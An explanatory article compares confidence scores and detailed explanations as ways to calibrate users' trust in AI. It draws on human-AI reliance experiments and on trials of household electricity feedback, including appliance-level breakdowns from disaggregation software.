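# Detailed explanations or a confidence score: which calibrates users' trust in AI, and what household energy feedback can tell us

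## What is being compared: confidence scores, detailed explanations and calibrated trust

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions or recommends decisions is sometimes wrong, and its users often cannot tell when. Two common ways to help them are to attach a confidence score to each answer, a single number for how likely it is to be right, or to add a detailed explanation of why the system gave it. Both are meant to help users rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, which researchers call trust calibration. Experiments can test which does this better.

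A designer can show both a confidence score and a detailed explanation, but screen space and users' attention are limited. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) cite several studies suggesting that people may make worse decisions when a display overloads them with information about the system. Papantonis and Belle (2023) observe in *Why not both?* that a score offers no justification when the model errs, while working out a model's uncertainty from an explanation alone takes technical expertise and much mental effort. Chatbot users normally read fluent prose without ever seeing the probability that the model assigned to its answer, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

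Household energy feedback involves a similar choice. A display can show a home's total electricity use or a breakdown by appliance, which software usually estimates from the total. Trials in which few households kept looking at the breakdown serve as evidence that people generally neglect and distrust detail, a claim that would also count against detailed explanations from AI.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

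The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, begins with opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

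Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the system's output, such as adopting its answer over their own. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill. Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, reduces appropriate reliance to two measurable rates: how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

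Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, so calibrated trust in a poor system is low. A display that makes people trust a poor system more does harm, which is why Lee and See told engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also saw that a match on average is not enough. Trust has good *resolution* when it rises and falls with the system's capability, and good *specificity* when it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole.

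Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing choices, and the two measures overlap only partly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Questionnaires may also fail to separate concepts that researchers treat as distinct. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI's assessments of skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and probable accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so a participant's "trust" rating was close to an estimate of the assessment's accuracy.

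Counting choices can mislead too, since a person can agree with an AI without relying on it. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, in which people guessed salaries with a model's help, participants rated their reliance below 3 on a 7-point scale in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed. They had mostly followed their own intuition and happened to reach the same answer. Agreement also reveals little about judgement when the system is usually right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that users who accept everything from an accurate system will score well while merely complying. Their review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, but no agreed way of doing so. The most informative experiments therefore report people's responses to right and wrong answers separately.

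### An example with 100 answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It gives 60 of the answers a confidence score of 95%, and 57 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 57.5%, and 23 of those are right. These scores are calibrated because each matches the share of answers that are correct. If a user working alone would be right 70% of the time in either group, their results with the AI depend on when they follow it.

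| What the user does | Right among the 60 | Right among the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Follows the AI on the 60, works alone on the 40 | 57 | 28 | 85 |

The result in the last row is better than either the person's or the AI's alone. Zhang and colleagues describe how to achieve it by relying on the AI when its confidence is high and on one's own judgement when that confidence is low.

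Suppose a user knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time, and so gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. Over the 100 questions, that belief matches the AI's accuracy exactly, so the user is calibrated on average. But the user has no resolution, because they can't tell the 60 safer answers from the 40 doubtful ones. Since 80 is better than 70, it makes sense for them to follow the AI every time and accept all 20 of its errors.

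Steyvers and colleagues use two standard measures that separate these properties. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

It is zero for both the AI's scores in the example and the user who always believes 80%. A separate measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The AI's score is higher for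 the right answer in 969 pairs, equal in 562 and lower in 69, which gives an AUC of 0.78. For the user who always believes 80%, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

Good discrimination helps only if the user has a better alternative to the AI's doubtful answers. A user who was right half the time would have got 20 of the 40 doubtful answers right working alone, compared with the AI's 23, and would have done best by always following the AI. A user who was right more than 95% of the time should have ignored the AI. The score therefore changes what users should do only if their own accuracy lies between 57.5% and 95%.

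The same arithmetic can mislead experimenters. When the AI is much better than the participants, any display that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, whether or not they have learned to spot its errors. Zhang and colleagues cite Lai and Tan's study of deception detection, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Accuracy scores and several kinds of explanation improved people's decisions by making them accept the AI's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

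Measuring calibration also requires questions with known answers. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly picks the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was accurate, but the hiker's real problem was whether to go on, wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined problems with checkable answers, but object to using it where the goals and options are themselves unclear. Their objection limits how far results from quizzes and prediction tasks generalize, but scores and explanations can still be compared on questions that have a right answer.

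### Two senses of "detail"

A "detailed" display may describe the system at a finer level or give a different kind of information, and people often confuse the two. Lee and See distinguished between them. In their account, the level of detail ran from the whole system down to a single function or mode, and at any level the information could concern performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). A confidence score is information about performance, and an explanation is information about process. Modern AI displays can combine levels of detail and kinds of information in many ways.

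| Level | How likely the output is to be right | Why the system produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | One accuracy figure, such as 80% | The inputs that matter most on average |
| Single answer | A confidence score | The inputs or reasons behind this answer |
| Single claim | A warning on one doubtful sentence | The grounds for that sentence |
| Single word | A highlight on an uncertain word | The parts of the input that led to that word |

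A confidence score for each answer is therefore more detailed than one accuracy figure for the system, even though it is only a number. Papantonis and Belle gave some participants an intermediate level of detail: the share of high earners and the share of low earners that their model identified correctly.

The score usually comes from probabilities inside the model. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities that a language model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

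Explanations come in several forms. A *feature attribution* gives a number for how much each part of the input affected the output, such as how much education and marital status each contributed to a prediction of someone's income. The equivalent for an image is a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output. A *written rationale* gives the reasons for an answer in prose. A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Any of these may lack faithfulness, the term researchers use for how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output.

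To calibrate trust, an explanation must help users sort answers by how likely they are to be right, as the score does in the 100-answer example. Zhang and colleagues describe how a feature attribution might do this. When a model is unsure, perhaps no single feature stands out, and a user who sees only weak and conflicting contributions takes that as a warning. But the user has to infer the uncertainty, which a score would show directly.

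Detail can also simply persuade. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested the two senses of detail separately. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw separate verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the technical specifications, which is detail in the sense of level. Independently of that split, half received written explanations, which is detail in the sense of kind.

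Showing the separate verdicts increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced how often they overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations also led people to follow correct advice more often, from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. Participants who had both kinds of detail made the right decision 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for those who had neither, but always following the AI would have scored 75%. People did better because they agreed more often with an adviser that was more accurate than they were, and they became no better at finding its mistakes.

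Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. Participants therefore could not have used agreement to catch errors. They still treated it as reassurance, and disagreement did not change their decisions. The experiment is good evidence that people can mistake finer detail for proof, but it does not show what they would do with a breakdown that did distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

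## The Californian trials behind the claim that households neglect appliance breakdowns

The claim that people neglect and distrust appliance breakdowns rests largely on two trials in California, one with 70 households and one with 1,685. Each compared appliance breakdowns (*disaggregated feedback*) with totals alone (*aggregate feedback*). In *Does disaggregated electricity feedback reduce domestic electricity consumption?*, Kelly and Knottenbelt (2016) reviewed both trials and ten other studies. They found that in every direct comparison, totals saved at least as much electricity as breakdowns.

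Kelly had hoped to show the opposite. He had worked on disaggregation software for five years, drawn by early papers that suggested savings of 10% or more. Kelly (2016) recounts in *Do disaggregated electricity bills really help people to save energy?* that a colleague told him disaggregation was dead, and he began the review to prove the colleague wrong.

The studies in the review mainly measured electricity savings, which are only indirect evidence about attention and trust. If households save no electricity after receiving a breakdown, they may not have opened it, or they may have read it and disbelieved it, and the savings figure alone cannot show which.

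### How software estimates appliance use from one meter

Metering every appliance separately is expensive and tedious, so disaggregation software works from the home's total instead. George Hart of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began research on the technique in the mid-1980s. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. A meter records the home's total power at regular intervals, for instance every ten seconds.
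2. The software looks for sudden changes between stretches of steady use. Suppose the total is 300 watts, jumps to 2,300 and drops back three minutes later. Some appliance has drawn 2,000 watts for three minutes.
3. The software compares the size, length and shape of that change with the stored patterns, or "signatures", of known appliances and picks the closest match, in this case probably a kettle.
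4. It multiplies power by time to get energy. Here, 2,000 watts for a twentieth of an hour is 0.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The kettle's figure for the month is the sum of all such events.

The shape of the power signal matters because many appliances draw similar amounts of power. In his doctoral thesis, Kelly (2017) describes a bread maker that switched a 570-watt heater on and off about every 30 seconds, and a washing machine whose motor made the power swing rapidly by about 200 watts. Some meters also record reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and an appliance without doing useful work. A refrigerator draws some reactive power and a heater draws none, so this measurement can distinguish two appliances of the same wattage.

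Newer systems learn the patterns from examples. Kelly trained a separate neural network for each of five appliances, using data from homes where meters had recorded both the appliance's power use and the home's total. Training adjusted each network until its output resembled the appliance's real power use. The network could then estimate that use from the total alone, even in a home outside the training data. Bidgely, the Californian company whose website both trials used, takes a similar approach. Nguyen (2015), presenting the product for the company, lists a database of appliance signatures and machine learning. Bidgely's chief executive told the trade publication Utility Dive that the large appliances it can track account for 70% to 80% of an average home's use.

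Errors arise when two appliances switch on or off at the same time, when a device draws little power or when readings are far apart. In half-hourly averages, the kettle in the example would appear as a rise of only 200 watts, which many other appliances could cause. Companies with infrequent readings may therefore estimate broad categories of use. Home Energy Analytics, another Californian company, combines hourly readings with a short household survey and sorts electricity use into five categories. One is the heating load, which it infers from use that rises in cold weather.

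### What the 2016 review found

Across the twelve studies, the average saving was 4.5%, weighted by the number of participants. Savings ranged from zero for a simulated washing machine in a laboratory to 38% in a four-home trial, where the figure did not cover the whole house. Kelly and Knottenbelt called their averaging crude. They could not do a full meta-analysis because six of the studies did not report how much the saving varied between homes.

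Two programmes account for 83% of the weight in that average. One is Home Energy Analytics' service, whose 1,623 users cut their electricity use by 6.1%, but there was no control group and some users received home visits. The other is the larger Californian trial, whose 2.1% saving was not statistically significant. Each study is also weighted by all its households, including those that never saw a breakdown. Counting only the households that did would raise the average to about 5%.

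Kelly and Knottenbelt thought the average saving of 4.5% was probably too high for the general population. People in all twelve studies had chosen to take part, so they were probably more interested in energy than most (opt-in bias). Eight studies also failed to control for the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. In an experiment with 6,350 participants, half received a weekly postcard saying only that they were in a study of their electricity use. The recipients used 2.7% less, which is more than half the review's average saving.

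Kelly and Knottenbelt estimated how much energy appliance breakdowns might save across the whole population. In the three studies that recorded how many people agreed to participate, the average was 16%. If only that share of the population responded, and each of those households saved 4.5%, the overall saving would be 0.16 × 4.5%, or about 0.7%. They gave 0.7% to 4.5% as the plausible range.

Kelly and Knottenbelt cited a separate meta-analysis that put the saving from aggregate feedback alone at 3%. That figure was adjusted for several biases, but the 4.5% average for breakdowns was not, so the gap between the two is poor evidence that breakdowns work better. They also found four direct comparisons, which are more informative. Totals did better in three, and the fourth was a tie. But two of the four, including the washing machine study that ended in the tie, were computer simulations, so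 the only direct comparisons they found in real homes were the two Californian trials.

### Sokoloski's trial in 70 homes

For her master's thesis, *Disaggregated Electricity Consumption*, Sokoloski (2015) recruited 70 households by mail in Vista, California, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first received appliance breakdowns through Bidgely's website, the second received an *in-home display*, a small always-on screen showing total use, and the third received no contact. Her main hypothesis was that the breakdowns would save the most electricity, but the results given in Kelly's slides for *Does disaggregated electricity feedback reduce domestic electricity consumption?* contradicted it.

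| Group | Views per day | Change in electricity use | Saving relative to no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website with breakdown | 0.86 | −0.5% | 3.0 points |
| In-home display with total | 8.16 | −8.1% | 10.6 points |
| No contact | – | +2.5% | – |

Display users looked at their feedback more than nine times as often as website users, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, display users felt more in control of their electricity use than they had at the start, while website users did not. Website users were also not significantly more willing than the others to replace large, inefficient appliances, a decision that a breakdown of electricity use by appliance should help with.

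This trial was the better designed of the two because it assigned homes randomly, but only 12 saw the breakdown, for about three weeks. A holiday or a few guests in one home could therefore noticeably shift the group's average. Sokoloski also found that households with low use increased it by 8.0% after receiving the breakdown, while those with high use cut it by 8.8%. The frugal households may have relaxed when they saw how little they used. The changes could also be regression to the mean, because households picked out for unusually high or low use tend to drift back towards normal even without feedback.

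### Pacific Gas and Electric's 2014 pilot

The larger trial involved 1,685 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility. For three months, about half had an in-home display and the rest had access to Bidgely's website. Customers could choose between the two, so any difference between the groups may reflect who chose each option. Kelly and Knottenbelt report no statistically significant saving across the whole pilot.

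In the survey, display users were more likely than website users to say that they had done something to reduce their electricity use. They were also more likely to use their device to work out how much power individual appliances drew. The display gave no breakdown by appliance, but users could switch an appliance on and see how much the live total rose. These customers evidently wanted to know about particular appliances, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that households have no interest in detail.

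Several website users said they did not trust the breakdown. This is the review's only direct evidence of distrust, and Kelly and Knottenbelt warned that the particular website might have caused it. Eight of the twelve studies could not have produced similar evidence, because they metered each appliance separately and had no software estimates to distrust.

Customers in the pilot on time-of-use tariffs, which charge more at peak hours, did cut their electricity use by 7.7%. According to Kelly and Knottenbelt, this subgroup had 142 display users and 136 website users, so just over half had the display of totals. A saving across such a mixed group cannot show that appliance breakdowns work. Subgroup results also need caution when a trial shows no overall effect, because the more ways researchers divide the participants, the more likely one group is to show a large change by chance.

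Some press coverage dropped the qualifications from Bidgely's savings figure. The company's March 2015 press release, *Study: Bidgely Helps PG&E Pilot Participants Save Up To 7.7%*, attributed the saving to "select participants" among about 850 users of its service. Utility Dive kept "select" and "up to". Greentech Media's *How Energy Disaggregation Can Inspire Efficiency* omitted both, reporting that participants had cut their use by an average of 7.7%, and compared that figure with an average of 2% for Opower, a rival company that advised utilities' customers on saving energy.

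The coverage presented a result for 278 people with two different products as the average effect of one product on 850 people. None of the three articles mentioned that the pilot as a whole had found no significant saving. Bidgely's chief executive argued in both trade publications that customers on time-of-use tariffs had already trimmed their use, so other homes might save more. The pilot doesn't support this, since most of its participants were outside the subgroup and the overall saving was still too small to distinguish from zero.

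The pilot does not establish that appliance breakdowns work well, as the press coverage suggested, or that people do not want them, as a reader might conclude from the review's abstract.

### Totals on a display, breakdowns on a website

In both trials, the total appeared on a screen that was always on, while the breakdown appeared on a website that people without the display had to remember to visit. Because both the information and the device differed, the trials cannot show which caused the difference in results. Kelly and Knottenbelt recognized this problem and suggested that displays might simply work better than websites. They found no field study that had compared totals and breakdowns on the same type of device. A later German trial did so by showing both in the same app.

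According to a note in Kelly's thesis, the website showed the home's total in real time as well as the appliance breakdown, which arrived later. But website users had no screen that kept the total in view, and many of them seldom opened the site.

A Swedish study shows how much this can matter. It gave about 2,000 households access to a website with a clear analysis of their total electricity use, without any appliance breakdown. Only 32% ever visited it. Those who did cut their use by 15% on average and kept the saving up over the four years of the study, while those who did not visit saved nothing. The average over all households follows from multiplying uptake, the share of people who looked, by the effect on those people:

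average saving = uptake × saving among visitors = 0.32 × 15% ≈ 5%

More than two-thirds of these households ignored a website that showed only totals, so ignoring a website is not good evidence that people dislike detailed information. The 15% figure may also overstate the website's effect, because households chose whether to visit, and those that did may have been planning to save electricity anyway.

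Sokoloski's figures can also be roughly divided into uptake and effect. The display group saved 10.6 points relative to the control group with 8.16 views a day, or 1.3 points per daily view. The website group saved 3.0 points with 0.86 views a day, or 3.5 points per daily view. Savings may not rise in proportion to views, and 12 homes are too few for a precise comparison. Still, her results are compatible with people rarely looking at the breakdown but benefiting more each time they do.

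Displays can also lose people's attention. Carol Stimmel, founder of the consultancy Manifest Mind, told Utility Dive that her firm used the phrase "Mean Time to Kitchen Drawer" for how quickly people put such gadgets away and forgot them. Watching how much power the dryer draws, she said, is "fun once". Trials of three weeks or three months may end before people lose interest. Savings also vary between trials. *Debunking IHD Misconceptions*, by Churchwell, Gupta and Mandelman, reports that an earlier PG&E pilot with displays in 354 homes saved an estimated 5%. The 2014 pilot, in which half the customers had a display, found no significant saving overall.

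A utility deciding what to give its customers may not care about the confound, since it is choosing between real products. These usually show breakdowns on a website because a better screen costs more. Kelly notes that British energy suppliers have to provide displays free of charge, so even a few extra pennies would be unattractive. The Californian trials are therefore relevant, if weak, evidence for a utility to choose the simple display, but the confound matters a great deal to any general claim about how people respond to detail.

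Sokoloski suggested giving people both, with the total on a display and the breakdown on a website. The display might prompt them to look up which appliance was responsible. Neither Californian trial tested this combination.

### Whether the breakdowns deserved to be trusted

If the estimates were poor, the website users who doubted their breakdowns had well-calibrated trust. Householders can sometimes see that an estimate is implausible. Kelly reproduces a breakdown from another company, Smappee, that listed two clothes irons and showed one as the home's biggest user of electricity, at 62 kWh in a month. He calculated that someone would have had to iron for about two hours every day to use that much. Most errors are harder to spot because few people know how much electricity their refrigerator should use.

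PG&E sponsored a blind test of three commercial products, which Baker, Fuller and colleagues (2016) describe in *Can We Find the End Use in Smart Metering Data?* Each company received one-minute readings of total electricity use from more than 80 homes, but no information about the occupants or appliances. Six of the homes had meters on about 60 devices or circuits, but the companies did not know which six. From December 2014 to April 2015, the companies estimated how much electricity each home used for purposes such as lighting, cooking and air conditioning. Baker and colleagues then compared the estimates with the measurements, using only the hours in which the two records of total use agreed to within 10%.

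The product that came closest overall, code-named Green, looked accurate on several large uses until the researchers examined separate months and homes.

| Use | Green's estimate for all six homes, as a share of measured use | On closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning | 90% over five months | 20% to 250% in individual months |
| Lighting | 70% to 80% in each month | 40% to 140% in individual homes |
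| Pool and spa pumps | 100% over five months | Included a home that had only a fountain pump |

The air-conditioning estimate was almost right over the whole period because underestimates in some months cancelled out overestimates in others. Suppose a family's air conditioning costs $20 a month. Errors of that size would put it at $4 in one month and $50 in another, so the family might think that a new habit had failed when it had worked. The product was accurate on average but unreliable in individual cases, like the user in the 100-answer example who always believes 80%. The test ran through winter and early spring, when the homes used little air conditioning, so a small error in kilowatt-hours was a large percentage error. The estimates might have been more accurate in hot months.

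Two of the three products also failed to detect electric car charging in two of the three homes that had electric cars, although it was one of the largest uses of electricity in the test. Green's estimate for space heaters was 6.3 times the measured figure. All three products assigned too much electricity to an "other" category and too little to the appliances that a householder might want to know about.

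This does not prove that Bidgely's breakdowns were wrong, because Baker and colleagues did not name the companies they tested. The pilot's equipment also took readings about every 30 seconds, twice as often as in the blind test, which should have made its estimates somewhat better. But the test was in the same utility's area and began as the pilot was ending, so it is a fair indication of what such software could do at the time customers expressed their doubts.

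San Diego Gas & Electric, another Californian utility, had already found such estimates hard to check. Its study, *Residential Disaggregation*, compared products from four companies in 11 homes in 2013 and 2014. Several appliances often shared a circuit, some homes had more than one refrigerator, and the records had gaps, so the researchers focused on appliances that had their own circuit. Mayhorn, Butzbaugh and Meier (2023) report in *A Field Study of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring Devices* that the best product's estimates were 74% to 88% accurate for electric cars, pool pumps and refrigerators. Estimates were better when readings were taken every ten seconds rather than less often, and when the companies were told which appliances a home contained.

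Mayhorn and colleagues ran a newer test in eight homes near Portland, Oregon, between 2018 and 2020. They started with three products and soon dropped two, one because it was inaccurate and the other because of problems with data access and communications. The third had its own sensors in the electrical panel, which took about a million readings a second. To score it, they used a measure called the match rate, which compares estimated and true energy use day by day:

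match rate = Σ smaller of the two values ÷ Σ larger of the two values

This measure penalizes errors that would cancel out in a comparison of totals. If an appliance uses 10 kWh on each of two days and the software estimates 2 and then 18, the two-day total is right. But the match rate is (2 + 10) ÷ (10 + 18), or 43%, which Mayhorn and colleagues classed as poor. They called a rate of at least 70% good and one between 50% and 70% fair.

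By that standard, the product was good only for water heaters. It was fair for refrigerators, dryers and air conditioners, and poor for cooking equipment, furnace fans, clothes washers and dishwashers. It typically failed to detect at least two appliances in a home.

A resident would probably have had a worse impression than these ratings suggest. Mayhorn and colleagues left undetected appliances out of the match rates and paired each real appliance with the product's best-fitting estimate, regardless of how the product had labelled it. In one case the software detected a heat pump's electricity use but labelled it a "motor". After the researchers corrected the label, the match rate was a respectable 59%, but a resident would have seen a motor they could not identify and no heat pump. A Wisconsin pilot had a related problem. Focus on Energy (2022), the state's energy-efficiency programme,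 warned that several listed devices of the same type might be a single device in different modes.

Faster sensors and better algorithms had thus not made these products dependable by 2020, and distrust of the cruder versions in the 2014 pilot was reasonable. But customers may have rejected good estimates along with bad ones. We can't tell, because Kelly does not report how many people distrusted the breakdown or how accurate the estimates for their homes were. Kelly and Knottenbelt suggested that people might trust breakdowns more if the software became more accurate, or if designers found a way to show which estimates were uncertain. The second suggestion amounts to giving each line of the breakdown a confidence score.

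## A German trial that showed totals and appliance breakdowns in the same app

The Californian trials could not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the device displaying it. In *Disaggregate Consumption Feedback*, Gerster, Andor and Goette (2025) avoided this problem by giving 700 German households the same phone app, with an added appliance page for some of them. Households with the extra page used 4.8% less electricity than those that saw only totals. The figures below come from the May 2025 version of the paper, which is forthcoming under the same title in *The Economic Journal* (Gerster, Andor and Götte, 2026).

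### How the trial worked

The households were customers of one large utility, and most joined the trial between November 2016 and January 2017. Installers fitted each home with a smart meter that recorded electricity use about once a second. Of the 700 households, 140 were randomly assigned an app that showed only totals, and 560 an app that also showed a breakdown by appliance.

The totals-only app showed the home's live power use and the cost of the month's electricity so far. Users could also compare their consumption with their own past use and with other participants' use. The other households had all of this plus a page showing monthly use, cost and a score from 0 to 100 for each of six categories: refrigeration, washing machine, dishwasher, dryer, oven and always-on devices. Software estimated these figures from the meter readings once a day, so they appeared the day after the appliance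 had run. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding a breakdown to totals, not the effect of a breakdown alone.

About three-quarters of the households with the breakdown also took part in monthly challenges to improve the score of a particular appliance. Some could win money, some saw how they ranked against others, and some had both. Gerster and colleagues separated the effect of the challenges, which could have accounted for the saving, from that of the breakdown. The challenges made no detectable difference, and the breakdown alone still saved 4.5%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

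### Effects on electricity use

The main estimate is a saving of 4.8%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 7.9%. The average household used about 10 kWh a day, so it saved about half a kilowatt-hour a day. This result comes from the meter's record of total use, so it does not depend on how accurate the appliance estimates were.

The effect of the totals is much less certain. The trial had no randomized group without feedback because the utility was unwilling to install meters in participants' homes and then show them nothing. Gerster and colleagues instead matched each totals-only household, by past consumption and billing dates, with a customer of the same utility who already had a smart meter but received no feedback. The totals-only households used 0.9% less than their matches, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which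 is compatible with anything from a saving of about 5% to an increase of about 3%. The two groups may also have differed in ways the matching missed.

The breakdown's effect varied greatly between appliances. The table shows the difference between households with the breakdown and those with totals only.

| Category | Difference in electricity use | Standard error (points) | Difference in yearly cost |
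|---|---|---|---|
| Other appliances | −7.2% | 2.6 | −€36.9 |
| Dryer | −43.9% | 15.9 | −€7.2 |
| Dishwasher | −9.1% | 8.5 | −€2.5 |
| Washing machine | −2.8% | 6.4 | −€1.2 |
| Refrigeration | −0.7% | 4.1 | −€0.7 |
| Always on | −0.2% | 4.6 | −€0.3 |
| Oven | +2.4% | 15.1 | +€0.5 |

Only the changes for dryers and "other appliances" were statistically significant. The second category covered devices the app did not itemize, such as lights, televisions and computers, and accounted for about three-quarters of the money saved. A dryer uses a lot of power and is easy to do without, since people can hang their clothes up instead. But dryers accounted for little of the homes' electricity, so even a 44% cut saved only about €7 a year.

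The breakdown had its largest effect on the appliances it left out. Gerster and colleagues' explanation is that occupants can work out what these use by subtracting the itemized appliances from the total. Suppose a home uses 10 kWh a day, and its occupants think the itemized appliances account for 7, leaving 3 for everything else. If the breakdown shows that those appliances use only 4.5, the occupants learn that everything else uses 5.5, which gives them a reason to turn off devices that aren't itemized, such as the television.

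The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the appliance page made people think about electricity more often. Gerster and colleagues do not report what households believed about the untracked devices, so we cannot tell from the trial which is right. The app's software may also have assigned too much electricity to "other appliances", as the products in the Californian blind test did, in which case some households will have cut back because of an exaggerated figure.

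### What households believed about their electricity use

Before the trial, Gerster and colleagues asked households to estimate their annual electricity use and compared the answers with their latest bills. The average estimate was 3,628 kWh and the average bill 3,539 kWh, a difference of 2.5%. Households that used more also gave higher estimates, by 0.93 kWh for each extra kilowatt-hour on the bill. These figures cover 497 households and exclude the heaviest users and the most extreme answers, so they may somewhat overstate how accurately households estimate their use.

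Households knew much less about their appliances. When asked to compare the power of a laptop, a dishwasher, a tumble dryer and a portable heater with that of a 100-watt light bulb, more than half of those who answered made at least one mistake in the order. Like the user in the 100-answer example, they were right about the total but poor at telling its parts apart.

If the breakdown works by correcting such mistakes, it should help most in households that make them. Households with at least one mistake saved 4.3% (standard error 1.8), and those with none saved 1.4% (standard error 1.9). The difference is in the expected direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it is real. Gerster and colleagues also found that savings rose with the share of comparisons a household got wrong, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

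A more direct test is whether beliefs changed. Households estimated the monthly use of several appliances before the trial and again towards its end. Gerster and colleagues ranked each household's appliances by these estimates, ranked them again by the software's figures, and took the average distance between the two ranks:

rank error = average of |believed rank − measured rank|

A household that has every appliance in the right place scores 0, and random guessing scores 1.94 on average.

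| Group | Households | Rank error before | Rank error near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 66 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Totals and breakdown | 230 | 1.75 | 1.50 |

The second row averages the paper's results for the four subgroups that had the breakdown. Gerster and colleagues also give a combined result, a fall from 1.76 to 1.56, but it covers 296 households, the total for both rows.

Only the households with a breakdown improved, and the others learned almost nothing about their appliances from six months of totals. But the improvement was small, and at 1.50 the households with a breakdown were still much closer to random guessing than to a correct ranking. Households that had the breakdown but no challenges improved less, from 1.75 to 1.57, and that change was not significant at the usual 5% level. Fewer than half of the 700 households answered both surveys in full, and those that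 did were probably more interested than the rest.

The "measured" ranks also came from the same software that produced the breakdown. A household that believed a wrong estimate would have scored as better informed, so the survey doesn't show whether households learned the truth or just accepted what the app displayed. It is still useful evidence that at least some households neither ignored nor disbelieved the appliance page, because the beliefs of those who had it moved towards its figures.

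### How correcting the total can make a belief worse

Gerster and colleagues built a model of how such mistakes affect behaviour. In the model, *e* is the electricity that an appliance really needs each time someone uses it. What the person believes may differ from this because of two errors:

perceived use of appliance j = e_j + b_a + b_j

The shared error, b_a, is the same for every appliance. It is negative for someone who generally underestimates electricity use. The other error, b_j, applies only to appliance j. People weigh the benefit of running an appliance against what they think it costs, so they run it too much when they underestimate its use and too little when they overestimate it. The model assumes that feedback on totals removes the shared error and that a breakdown removes the appliance-specific ones.

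Suppose a washing machine and a dryer each need 1.0 unit of electricity per load, and the shared error is −0.2. The household also has an error of +0.2 for the washing machine and −0.2 for the dryer.

| | True use | Belief before feedback | After correcting the shared error | After correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Dryer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
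| Sum | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The household starts with a correct belief about the washing machine because its two errors cancel. Feedback on the total removes the −0.2 error and leaves the +0.2, so the belief rises to 1.2 and the household washes less than it should. The belief about the dryer improves from 0.6 to 0.8. The sum is now right, but the belief about each appliance is wrong by 0.2.

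Whether the household is better off overall depends on how strongly its use of each appliance responds to perceived cost. In the model, the harm from a wrong belief is proportional to the squared error multiplied by this responsiveness. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.04 for the washing machine and falls from 0.16 to 0.04 for the dryer, a change three times as large. Correcting only the total therefore helps the household unless its washing responds more than three times as strongly as its drying. Correcting the appliance-specific errors as well always helps.

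Under the model's assumptions, a correct total could mislead someone, but Gerster and colleagues did not observe this in the trial. These households already judged their total use well, so their shared error was close to zero and showing them totals could correct little, which fits the small estimate of 0.9%. The researchers also had no appliance data for the matched households without feedback, so they could not tell whether totals had led people to use particular appliances too little.

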